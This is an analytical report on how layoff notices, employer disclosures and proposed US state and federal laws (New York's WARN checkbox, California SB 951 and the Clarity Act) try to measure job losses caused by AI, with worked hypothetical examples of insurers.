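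The Act made notice more common, though it took a few years. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* uses a national survey that asks people who have lost jobs whether they had at least 30 days' written notice. The share with that much notice rose from about 9 per cent in 1990–91 to about 20 per cent in 1992–93, and it stayed near that level until 2022. An influential earlier study had concluded that the Act achieved little, but its data ended in 1991. Employers were probably slow to respond because many did not understand the law and few workers had yet sued. After the increase, about four in five displaced workers still had less than 30 days' written notice or none.

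### Whether notice helps workers find jobs

The best recent evidence comes from *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025), which covers 17,086 people displaced between 1993 and 2019. Of those who had at least a month's written notice, 85.2 per cent spent time out of work, compared with 89.3 per cent of the others. This comparison may overstate the benefit of notice, because workers who received it had also been in their jobs longer and earned more, and might have found new work faster anyway.

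To separate the effect of notice from these differences, Malik and Rabier used the notice laws that seven states passed between 2003 and 2019. They estimate that the laws raised the share of displaced workers who got at least a month's notice by about 4 percentage points. The Cleveland Fed found no visible increase when it compared three large states with such laws to three without, but its state samples were so small that it could easily have missed a 4-point increase. It did find that New York's 90-day rule raised the typical length of notice there from about 60 days to about 90.

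The standard statistical method for this kind of study gave an estimate that notice reduced the chance of a jobless spell by more than 70 percentage points. Malik and Rabier call this figure implausible and say the state laws changed too few people's notice to support a precise estimate. A second method, which concentrates on workers who probably received notice only because of a state law, gave a reduction of 4 to 7 points overall and about 9 points for people with no more than a high school education. Effects on weeks out of work and later earnings were too uncertain to establish.

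A reduction of about 5 points is believable, but the evidence for it is weak because it rests on the same small change in notice. If a state law gives notice to four more of every 100 displaced workers, and one in 20 of those four avoids a jobless spell as a result, the law prevents a jobless spell for one displaced worker in 500. Any study would struggle to detect an effect that small. Notice probably helps some people move straight into another job, but most who receive it still go through a jobless spell.

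### Whether notices predict unemployment claims

Officials can also use notices to forecast how many people will soon claim unemployment benefits. Three months before General Motors closed its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, in March 2019, it notified the state to expect about 1,600 layoffs. In the week of the closure, new claims in Ohio were about 1,500 above their recent level, close to the number in the notice, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator*.

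In *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022) collected about 75,000 advance layoff notices from 33 states and tested whether they predicted new claims for unemployment benefits in 28 of those states. After allowing for recent trends in claims, unemployment and employment, they found that when the number of workers covered by notices in a state rose by 1,000, new claims rose by about 270 the following month. That is less than 3 per cent of the average state's monthly total of about 10,000 new claims.

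Some workers covered by a layoff notice find other jobs or never claim unemployment benefits, and employers can cancel layoffs they have announced. Recent claims also contain some of the same information as the notices.

Notices performed better as an early sign of a national downturn. The number of workers covered by notices rose sharply in October 2008, two months before layoffs did in the federal survey of job turnover. Including notices also improved forecasts of the unemployment rate from 2008 to 2019 when the forecasts looked more than two months ahead. In March 2020, however, the typical notice period fell to about zero because employers had not foreseen the pandemic. Notices surged that month, but only as the layoffs began.

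Layoff notices can predict national job losses even though few layoffs require one, because large and small employers tend to cut staff together in a recession. Between 2000 and 2019, Krolikowski and Lunsford's national estimate of workers under notice had a correlation of 0.81 with layoffs at workplaces with 50 or more people, and 0.38 with layoffs at smaller ones. AI may not affect large and small employers at the same time. If accounting firms with ten employees stopped needing bookkeepers while manufacturers and hospitals kept hiring, the number of notices might not change. Krolikowski and Lunsford tested notices as a measure of total job loss, not as a way to spot a decline in one occupation.

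### How many departures a notice can cover

About 5.2 million Americans left or lost a job in October 2026, according to federal figures in webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Of these, 3.3 million quit and 1.6 million were laid off or dismissed; most of the rest retired, transferred or died. Even if employers had to give notice of every layoff and dismissal, the notices would cover at most 31 per cent of departures.

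Krolikowski and Lunsford estimate that advance notices covered about 1.5 per cent of private-sector layoffs and discharges between 2014 and 2018. At that rate, employers would have given notice to about 24,000 of the people laid off or discharged in October, or roughly one in every 220 people who left a job for any reason that month.

Advance notices would cover few job losses even if every employer complied. If employers still give notice of only 36 per cent of the events that require it, as GAO found for 2001, full compliance would raise coverage to about 4 per cent of layoffs and a little over 1 per cent of all departures. Those estimates are probably too high, because the current count includes many notices that federal law does not require.

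Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that layoffs and discharges were running at 1 per cent of employment a month, near historic lows, so WARN notices would have given officials little reason for concern. Twice as many people quit that month as lost their jobs, and the notices would not show which of the jobs they quit stayed unfilled.

WARN works best when a large employer closes a site, as at Lordstown, because officials learn the place, the date and the number of workers about two months ahead. It is much weaker for layoffs at sites that stay open, which is how an employer would usually cut jobs if AI took over only part of its work. Congress could make WARN more useful by dropping the one-third rule, as California has done. In 2001, dropping the rule could have extended the right to notice to as many as 415,000 workers beyond the 661,000 whose layoffs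 already appeared to require it.

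## Asking employers whether AI caused a layoff

Since March 2025, New York's Department of Labor has asked every employer that files a WARN notice to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must then specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* reported in May 2026 that more than 160 companies had filed notices in roughly the first year, and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, a lost contract, bankruptcy, the sale of the business or a move.

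Yet Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI between January and November 2026. Both records depend on what employers choose to say about their layoffs.

### New York's checkbox

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025, and its weaknesses were clear immediately. Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* noted that the proposal gave no guidance on how employers should present the information or what the state would do with it. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified one obstacle as employers' possible reluctance to admit AI's role.

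The department added the question to its online form, but the legislature did not add it to the state's WARN Act. Lawyers interpret this differently. Gutstein and Uddin describe the disclosure as a requirement, whereas National Law Review notes that employers may question whether they have to answer. Employers may also be unsure what counts as technological innovation. A hospital that buys better scheduling software, for instance, could argue that it counts or that it doesn't.

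It is also unclear how big a part technology must have played for an employer to report it. Both of those law-firm accounts describe a question about whether technology *contributed*, which would include a minor cause, while TheWrap describes a box for cuts *due to* technology, which sounds more like a main cause. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, told California legislators that none of New York's notices attributed layoffs solely to AI. That is true but understates the result, because no employer had named AI even as a contributor.

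In December 2026, Giella gave the same first-year result and mentioned no later notice that cited AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, says that until the state gives clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that advises companies on layoffs and helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and sorts them by reason. CME Group (2026) notes that the count draws on layoff data from state labour departments, so some layoffs probably appear in both New York's notices and Challenger's total. But Challenger takes the reasons from employers' announcements, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions that this is not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

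The categories leave little room for mixed causes. *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists 25 reasons for job cuts, and their counts add up exactly to the 477,033 cuts announced in the first seven months of the year. AI accounts for 112,713 of them, restructuring for 57,476 and cost-cutting for 34,702. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs partly because of AI and partly because sales have fallen, Challenger must either choose one category or split the number.

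Two announcements in July show how Challenger decides whether to count job cuts under AI. Visa said it would cut 7 per cent of its staff in an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts in utilisation review after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing people, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger could not tell which Datavant product the hospital was using, so it put the 12 posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

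Challenger placed 20,219 cuts in that category in 2025 but only Montefiore's 12 in the first seven months of 2026. Between the same periods, the cuts it attributed to AI rose from 54,836 to 112,713. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in how companies talk, but most of it cannot, because adding the doubtful cases to the 2025 AI total brings it to only about 75,000.

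Challenger counts a job cut when the employer announces it, which may be years before anyone leaves. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists Procter & Gamble's plan, announced in November, to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier, so the plan probably accounts for most of the increase.

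A few large plans can therefore greatly change the monthly figures. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, but for only about 8,700 in August, September and October combined. The November figure was 20,992, more than sixteen times October's, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. This increase does not show that sixteen times as many people lost work to AI. But an announcement can give up to four years' warning, far more than a WARN notice, if the company carries out the plan.

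### Why the two records disagree

Much of the gap arises because the records cover different layoffs. New York had 22,620 of the 477,033 cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted in the first seven months of 2026, or just under 5 per cent. If employers there had blamed AI as often as employers nationally, they would have cited it for about 5,300 cuts. The real number was probably lower, because Challenger found little AI-related cutting outside the technology sector, and California and Washington had almost six times as many cuts of all kinds as New York.

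The dates differ too. More than half of the AI cuts that Challenger counted in 2026 came in May or later, after New York's first year had ended. The 12 posts at Montefiore were also too few to require a notice, even under New York's threshold of 25. These differences would explain why few employers ticked the box, but they do not fully explain why none did.

Another possibility is that AI has displaced few people, in which case New York's employers answered honestly. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. Amazon said it was cutting 16,000 jobs to reduce bureaucracy and not because of AI, and a Yale Budget Lab report lends that claim some support (Fortune, 2026). If the claim is true, Amazon would have been right to leave a box about technology empty.

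New York's result is consistent with a low rate of AI layoffs, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. If AI had contributed to layoffs at 1 per cent of the companies that filed, and all of them answered honestly, there would still be a one-in-five chance that none of 160 companies would tick the box. The chance falls to about one in 25 if the share is 2 per cent, and to less than one in 3,000 if it is 5 per cent. So even with perfect honesty, the first year's filings rule out a share much above 2 per cent but give officials little information about smaller shares.

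Some evidence also suggests that the true share is above zero. In the New York Fed's regional survey, 4 per cent of the service firms using AI blamed it for recent layoffs. Those firms were answering researchers rather than filing a legal notice, and many may have laid off too few people to need one. Still, some employers in the area were willing to blame AI when admitting it had no consequences for them.

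Admitting on a WARN notice that AI caused a layoff could be expensive. Under the nurses' new contract at Montefiore, the hospital would have to meet union leaders if it replaced staff with AI, so how it describes its software matters. A bill before New York's legislature would go much further. For 90 days, employers that displaced workers with technology would have to keep them on, pay them equivalent wages or retrain them, and wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, according to National Law Review. A company that expects such a law has a reason not to start recording AI layoffs in writing.

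Companies sometimes admit in other legal documents that AI led to job cuts. Oracle, the software company, told investors in its annual report that deploying AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. But warning investors about risks protects a company against later complaints that it hid them, a benefit it does not get from telling the labour department.

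Andy Challenger says that naming AI as the cause of layoffs can win over investors while driving away current and prospective employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume.org, a CV website, in which 59 per cent admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". One survey by a CV website is thin evidence, but the managers' admission is more believable because it reflects badly on them.

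The vague wording of New York's question is a weaker explanation by itself. Confused employers would make mistakes in both directions, some ticking the box wrongly and others wrongly leaving it empty. Confusion would produce a uniform "no" only if employers also had a reason to prefer that answer. Most likely, few layoffs large enough to need a notice involved AI, and the employers responsible for those few saw no reason to volunteer it. Challenger's total probably overstates how many people AI has replaced, though it also misses employers that never mention AI.

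Compulsory questions could also make companies' voluntary announcements less informative. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. If employers also left the AI box unticked on a state's form, the state would have fewer candid announcements to compare their answers with.

### Which layoffs AI causes

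Both New York and Challenger leave employers to decide what it means for AI to cause a layoff. A precise definition is that AI caused the layoffs that would not have happened without it. For one company over a fixed period:

AI-caused layoffs = actual layoffs − layoffs there would have been without AI

Whether AI caused a layoff depends on the period being measured. If AI leads a company to lay off a worker in March who would have lost the job in September anyway, it caused a layoff in the first half of the year but not in the year as a whole. AI can also prevent layoffs, because a struggling company might use it to cut its prices and keep its customers.

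The answer also depends on what "without AI" means. When Autodesk, a maker of design software, cut 1,350 jobs in 2025, its chief executive said one reason was to move money into AI investment, according to Fortune (2025). Without AI, some of those people might have kept their jobs, even if no software took over their work. Oracle's layoffs are harder to classify because there are two explanations, which could apply to different workers. Press coverage cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described about 30,000 layoffs in March 2026 as a way to pay for AI infrastructure, while Oracle's annual report attributed reductions to the use of AI across the company's operations.

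All of these count under the broad definition, as do layoffs at an insurer that loses customers to a rival with better AI. A training office most needs to know about layoffs in which software took over the work, because demand for those occupations may not recover. Someone laid off so that the employer could buy computer chips may find the same job at another company.

Even for that narrower group, the wording of the question can change the answer. Three hypothetical insurers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each have 400 claims handlers, introduce AI software and lay off 100 people. Ash has as many claims as before, but the software lets each handler deal with a third more, so it needs only 300 handlers. Birch has lost customers and has 10 per cent fewer claims, so it would have needed only 360 handlers without the software. The software lets each handler deal with 20 per cent more claims, which reduces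 the number to 300. Cedar's claims have fallen by 22 per cent, so it would have needed only 312 handlers without the software, which lets each handler deal with just 4 per cent more claims and reduces the number to 300.

| | Layoffs | Layoffs without AI | Layoffs AI caused | "In whole" | "In substantial part" | "In part" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 100 | 40 | 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
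| Cedar | 100 | 88 | 12 | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Total | 300 | 128 | 172 | | | |

If a state counts every layoff at a company that answers yes, it will count 100 AI layoffs when it asks whether AI caused them "in whole" and 300 when it asks "in part". Asking "in substantial part" will give 200, or 300 if Cedar's 12 per cent counts as substantial. None of these totals matches the correct figure of 172.

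Asking for a number instead of a yes or no would help if employers all calculated it the same way. Birch's managers would have to estimate how many people they would have laid off without the software. They might well estimate instead how many the software would have displaced if sales had held up, which is easier. That gives 67, because 333 handlers could then have done all the work. Falling sales alone would have eliminated 40 jobs, so the two figures add up to more than the 100 people who left. About seven jobs would have gone for either reason, so managers can honestly attribute them to the software, to falling sales or to both.

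### California's question, from bill to law

Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced California's SB 951 in February, and its wording changed several times before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, describes the version amended in April, and the Assembly committee's analysis describes the version of 22 June.

| | April | 22 June | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
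| Length of notice | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Size of layoff | 25 workers or 25 per cent of staff, whichever is less | 50 workers within 30 days | Whatever already requires a California notice |
| AI's share of the cause | "In whole or primarily" | "In whole" | "In whole or in substantial part" |
| Independent contractors | Included after six months | Included after six months | Left out |
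| Name of the AI vendor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for adopting the technology | Yes | No | No |
| Whether retraining is available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right to bid first for other jobs at the company | Yes, above 100 workers | Yes, above 100 workers | No |

The June test, "in whole", would have made the law almost useless. Birch could have laid off 60 people because of AI without reporting any of them. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that AI can almost never be proved to be the only cause of a layoff, and cited New York's empty record as evidence. The committee agreed that AI was unlikely ever to be the sole cause, so it widened the test to "in whole or in substantial part". Employers will now have to report more layoffs than under the wording the group objected to.

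The committee also abandoned the plan for a separate notice law. Under the June version, a single set of layoffs could have fallen under two laws with different rules about who counted as a worker and which officials employers had to notify. The signed law instead adds questions to the ordinary California notice and, as Littler notes, leaves the existing coverage thresholds, 60-day period and penalties unchanged. Legislators gave up a good deal of coverage by dropping the April threshold. An office of 80 people that replaced 25 of them with AI would have had to report under the April version, but not under the signed law.

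The signed text of SB 951 requires an employer whose layoffs meet the test to begin the notice with the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement." The employer must give the number, occupation and work location of the layoffs that are "substantially due" to AI or other automation, describe the job functions the technology will take over, and state the technology's category or type. Birch, for example, might report that it is laying off 60 claims handlers in Sacramento and that document-processing AI will take over checking routine claims. Those details could be much more useful to a training office than a ticked box, because they identify the tasks that other claims handlers may soon stop doing.

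The amendments that the committee published on 1 July still required employers to name the vendor, but the bill that both houses approved on 31 August did not. With the vendor's name, officials could have noticed that several insurers had cut staff after buying the same product and warned workers at other companies that had bought it. A category such as "document-processing AI" is too broad for that. Employers had some reason to resist, since Ogletree Deakins had advised them to check whether their contracts with vendors allowed them to disclose the name.

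California has not defined "substantial part". Its standard jury instructions for injury cases treat a factor as substantial if it is more than remote or trivial, even when it is not the only cause. Cedar might have to report its 12 layoffs if courts read SB 951 the same way, but not if they take "substantial" to mean close to half. SB 951 uses a looser phrase, "in whole or in part", when it defines an end to hiring caused by AI, so the legislature evidently meant the layoff test to be stricter.

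The law also adds no penalty for leaving AI out of a notice. California's existing penalties are for failing to give notice, and an employer that files on time without mentioning AI could argue that it has given notice. A court might disagree and rule that an incomplete notice doesn't count. Until one does, an employer unsure whether to mention AI risks more from the publicity of mentioning it than from leaving it out.

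Employers will probably have to answer the new questions from 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but the signed text sets no delayed start date, and California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January of the following year.

The state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of the AI notices and a quarterly statewide summary of the displacement they report. The quarterly figures will come too late to warn the workers they cover. If an employer files on 2 January for layoffs 60 days later, the workers will leave on 3 March, four weeks before the quarter ends. The figures will instead be useful for showing which occupations employers keep naming over several quarters. However, the law does not require the department to break the totals down by occupation, and it does not set a deadline for publishing them after each quarter.

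California will also provide a better test of employers' candour than New York has. According to Blumenfeld, California employers announced 137,050 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. If they blamed AI for the same share as employers nationally, they attributed about 28,000 of those cuts to it. Many of these would not require a notice because they are too small, are planned for years ahead or will happen through attrition. But if a year with similar announcements produces notices that attribute only a few dozen layoffs to AI, differences in coverage will no longer plausibly explain the gap.

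The rules could change again before that comparison is possible. In May 2026 Newsom ordered the state's labour agency to review the whole layoff-notice law and recommend updates. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that legislators should wait for the result, but the legislature passed SB 951 first. *Will California's WARN Act Catch Up With AI?* (Young, 2026) put the deadline in late November, but there was no public sign of the recommendations in early December. They could still address parts of the law that SB 951 did not change, including the 50-worker threshold.

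### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026 as part of Public Act 26-15, which also requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. According to Giella, employers must assess in their layoff notices whether job cuts are "connected to AI deployment" or to other changes in technology. "Connected to" is about as broad as a test can be. If employers apply it literally, Cedar would have to report, and so perhaps would a company like Autodesk that cuts staff to pay for AI. California's law would probably not cover layoffs to pay for AI, because it covers only technology "replacing or automating employment positions".

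In Congress, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would make employers disclose any mass layoff in which AI "was a substantial factor", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would also set up a Labor Department research hub on AI and work, whose staff could compare employers' disclosures with other evidence.

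One advantage of a federal rule is that it would ask every employer the same question. If Ash, Birch and Cedar each gave notice in New York and answered the checkbox honestly, they would link all 300 layoffs to technology. In California, the same three companies would report 160 AI layoffs, or 172 if Cedar had to answer. New York would appear to have more AI layoffs, even though the same number of people had lost their jobs for the same reasons.

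## Regular reports on AI and staffing

New York's WARN notices include a checkbox for AI, but the many firms with no large layoff to report don't file them. Under a regular reporting rule, every covered firm must file a staffing report on a set date, even if it has laid off no one. Because these reports would include firms with no layoffs, officials could calculate what share of covered firms AI had affected and whether that share was rising.

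New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require companies to report every year on their use of AI and their staffing. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) describes the requirement as the first of its kind in the United States. Members of both houses of Congress have proposed requiring quarterly reports.

### New York's annual return

The AI Labor Information Act passed the state Senate by 38 votes to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35 in June 2026, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors, Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, want regular data showing where the state should pay for training, as they explain in New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). An earlier Hinchey bill would also have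 taxed companies that replaced workers with AI, but she dropped the tax because the sponsors had no clear answer about where the money would go.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) would require reports from any company that does business in New York and either employs more than fifty people or is publicly traded. Legislators widened the coverage twice. The first version applied to businesses "resident in" the state with more than a hundred employees. The second extended this to businesses "doing business in" the state, and the third lowered the threshold to fifty.

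By 1 March each year, a covered business would report on the previous calendar year. It would estimate how many employees it had displaced or given fewer hours "due in full or in part" to the use of AI. It would also estimate how many it had hired or given more hours for the same reason, and how many vacated posts it had decided not to refill.

In the rest of the return, the business would describe its objectives in using AI, how often and for how long it uses it, its human oversight, how it protects sensitive personal data, and its other safeguards. Most of this would be little help in predicting job losses. National Law Review says employers would have to describe the tasks that AI performs, but the New York State Senate text lists objectives rather than tasks. An insurer could truthfully write "faster service" without revealing that the software checks claims, work that claims handlers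 used to do.

The state's Department of Labor would design the form and could add questions about AI's effects on hiring and business. It would have to publish a report within 120 days of the 1 March deadline that analyses the effects by sector, location and business size.

If an insurer displaced staff at the start of January 2027, it would not have to tell the state until 1 March 2028, and the state would not have to publish until 29 June 2028, almost 18 months after the displacement. For staff displaced on 31 December 2027, the delay would be six months, so the average would be about a year if losses were spread evenly. Some company reports would probably arrive late, because a business that missed the deadline would have 90 days to comply after the state notified it. If the law had been in force in 2025, the state's report on that year would have been due almost ten months after Salesforce's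 chief executive revealed the company's support job cuts.

As of early December 2026, there was no announcement that Governor Hochul had signed or vetoed the bill. The deadline is the end of the year, according to National Law Review. Hochul finished acting on 61 other bills in November and vetoed 21 of them (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). One of the 21 was a different AI bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that answers might be wrong. Hochul objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She might have the same objection to a single staffing form for restaurant chains and software companies.

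If Hochul signs the bill unchanged, the first returns will be due on 1 March 2027 and will cover 2026. Many employers will not have kept the necessary records for that year. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) suggests that Hochul might sign the bill after agreeing with legislators to postpone the first deadline. She negotiated later changes of this kind to at least five of the bills she signed in November.

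### The federal quarterly return

The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would produce figures much sooner. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced it in November 2025 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version with the same reporting requirements, H.R. 9352, on 18 June 2026. The Senate bill was still in committee in September 2026, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

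The Clarity Act would cover all publicly traded companies and all federal agencies from the start. The Labor Secretary would have 180 days to write rules deciding which private companies to add, based on factors such as the number of employees, revenue and industry. Including agencies matters because the Trump administration has often defended its cuts to the federal workforce by saying that AI can do the work, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for agencies to report AI-related job cuts* notes.

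Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, a covered employer would report how many of its layoffs in the United States were "substantially due" to AI taking over the workers' functions. It would also report how many people it had hired or was retraining because of AI, and how many vacated posts it had decided not to fill. It would not have to report cuts in workers' hours.

For each of these effects, the employer would give an industry code from the standard federal list. The bill does not require the employer to name the occupation or the place. If a bank in Ohio replaced its call-centre staff, those job losses could appear in the national total for banking alongside those of loan officers in Texas, and a training office in Ohio would not know that any had happened locally. The Labor Secretary could fix this by regulation, because the bill lets the Secretary ask for any other information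 about AI's effects on jobs. New York's published report would include location, but it would not have to include occupation either.

The Secretary could also add the questions to an existing Labor Department or Census Bureau survey and let employers comply by answering it. This would save them a separate form. But most business surveys go to a sample of firms, and the bill requires every covered employer to report. The bill does not specify how a listed company outside the sample should comply.

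The option partly answers Kertai's objection in *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* (2025) that it would be better to improve Census surveys than to create a new company report. Kertai also argues that the bill duplicates existing information, because the government already collects layoff and hiring figures and WARN notices. This objection is weaker because neither the monthly turnover survey nor the federal WARN notice records whether AI was the cause.

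The Labor Department would have to publish its summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of each quarter. On the most natural reading, a layoff at the start of January would appear in figures published by 30 May, five months later. But the bill requires each quarter's report to summarise the disclosures that employers *submitted* during that quarter, and employers would submit their January-to-March figures in April. On a literal reading, those figures would go in the April-to-June report, due by 29 August. The sponsors probably did not intend an eight-month delay, and Congress could remove the ambiguity by changing a few words.

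Every second quarter, the department would also have to estimate AI's net effect on jobs. If a company laid off fifty claims handlers and hired fifty software engineers, the net effect would be zero, even though few of the claims handlers could take the new jobs. The separate totals for layoffs and hires would therefore be more useful than the net figure for planning how to help laid-off workers.

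### Other bills in Congress

GovAI counted six bills on AI and jobs introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that they mainly aimed to collect better data and support training. Besides the Clarity Act, the most important for reporting is the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI to existing federal surveys and to layoff notices. The Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a commission to study the subject. The other three, the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, deal mainly with education and training.

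A later proposal, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, from Warner and the Republican senator Ted Budd, would ask AI providers and their business customers to report voluntarily how people use AI, broken down by type of task, place and age group. The data would not include how many people a firm had hired or laid off, and it would have to be at least 91 days old when submitted. According to The Conference Board, several leading AI companies support the bill.

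The second is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* explains that an employer would have to state in a WARN notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff. The employer would also have to describe the AI, estimate what percentage of the job losses it caused, and list any steps taken to retrain the workers first. Employers that made a reasonable, good-faith estimate would be protected if someone challenged it. The draft would also update federal surveys to measure AI use, but it would not require companies to file regular reports.

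| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Act | Listed companies, federal agencies and some private companies | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Every quarter |
| PREPARE Act | People and firms in existing surveys; employers making mass layoffs | AI use and its effects; AI's part in a layoff | With each survey; at each layoff |
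| Workforce Transparency Act | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | AI use by task, place and age | At least 91 days afterwards |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employers making mass layoffs | AI's part in the layoff | At each layoff |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | No employers | Nothing; a commission would study the subject | Not applicable |

Of these proposals, only the Clarity Act would require employers to report regularly on how AI has changed their own staffing. Warner sponsored both that bill and the voluntary one, so he evidently does not see them as alternatives. Combining them would make sense, because figures on AI use could show where staffing might change before employers report any changes.

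### What a firm would write on the form

The insurer in the earlier example has a hundred claims handlers and an AI system that can do a fifth of their work. Both returns would give very different results depending on how the insurer cut the work.

| What the insurer does | New York's return | Clarity Act return |
|---|---|---|
| Lays off 20 people | 20 | 20 |
| Cuts everyone's week from 40 hours to 32 | 100 | 0 |
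| Leaves 20 posts empty | Counted separately | Counted separately |
| Drops freelancers who did the same amount of work | 0 | 0 |
| Grows by a fifth without hiring | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows involve the same loss of work, 800 hours a week, but New York's figure would be five times larger when the insurer shortened everyone's week. The bill requires a single estimate that combines people who lost their jobs with people who lost any hours. The Department of Labor could easily improve the form by asking separately for the number of people who lost jobs, the number who lost hours, and the total hours lost.

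The bill also does not define "displaced". If the insurer moved twenty claims handlers to its sales team, they would lose their old jobs but stay with the company. One company might report all twenty as displaced, and another might report none.

The phrase "due in full or in part" also allows companies to count the same layoffs differently. Birch, the hypothetical insurer that would have laid off 40 of its 100 handlers even without AI, could report either 60 or all 100, because managers cannot say which 60 the software replaced. For Ash, Birch and Cedar together, the New York total could be anywhere from 172 to 300. The federal phrase "substantially due" is narrower, and Cedar might report none of its layoffs under it, because they were mostly due to falling sales.

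The count of people hired is even easier to inflate. If AI lowers an employer's costs and the business grows, the employer could attribute almost every new job "in part" to AI, including catering jobs at a new office.

New York's first version referred to "increased use" of AI, so employers could compare one year with the next. The final version refers only to "use". This covers a company that bought AI in 2025 and cut staff two years later, but the company must now estimate what its staffing would have been without any AI. That estimate becomes harder each year as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

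Employers may also disagree about what counts as AI, which New York's bill does not define. The Clarity Act borrows a federal definition from 2020 that covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Palagashvili (2026) told senators in *AI and the American Workforce* that wording can change survey results a great deal. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and asked instead whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 per cent, though firms had not suddenly changed their behaviour. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 per cent. Carol Rogers, another witness at the hearing, asked Congress for standard definitions so that "we compare apples to apples", according to Sen. Banks's office (2026).

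Senator George Borrello, who voted against New York's bill, asked whether it would count if he used ChatGPT for an advertisement instead of hiring someone. Under the bill's text, the employment figures fairly clearly would not include this, because he would have displaced no employee and left no previously filled post empty. A business with more than fifty staff would still have to describe its use of AI. Someone in advertising would lose work in Borrello's example, so it shows a gap in the bill's coverage more than a difficulty in filling in the form.

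Errors that stayed the same every year would not hide a trend, but employers are likely to change how they answer as lawyers, courts and the department settle what the words mean. The definition of AI could also change. The figures would therefore be least reliable in the first few years, when officials most want a warning.

A partial solution is to stop asking employers what caused staffing changes. Palagashvili proposes asking firms only about their use of AI, then linking the answers to existing federal records of hiring, departures and pay. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not. They would still have to account for the possibility that growing firms adopt AI first, but they would use the same method for every comparison instead of relying on separate estimates from thousands of managers.

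### Owners, contractors and small firms

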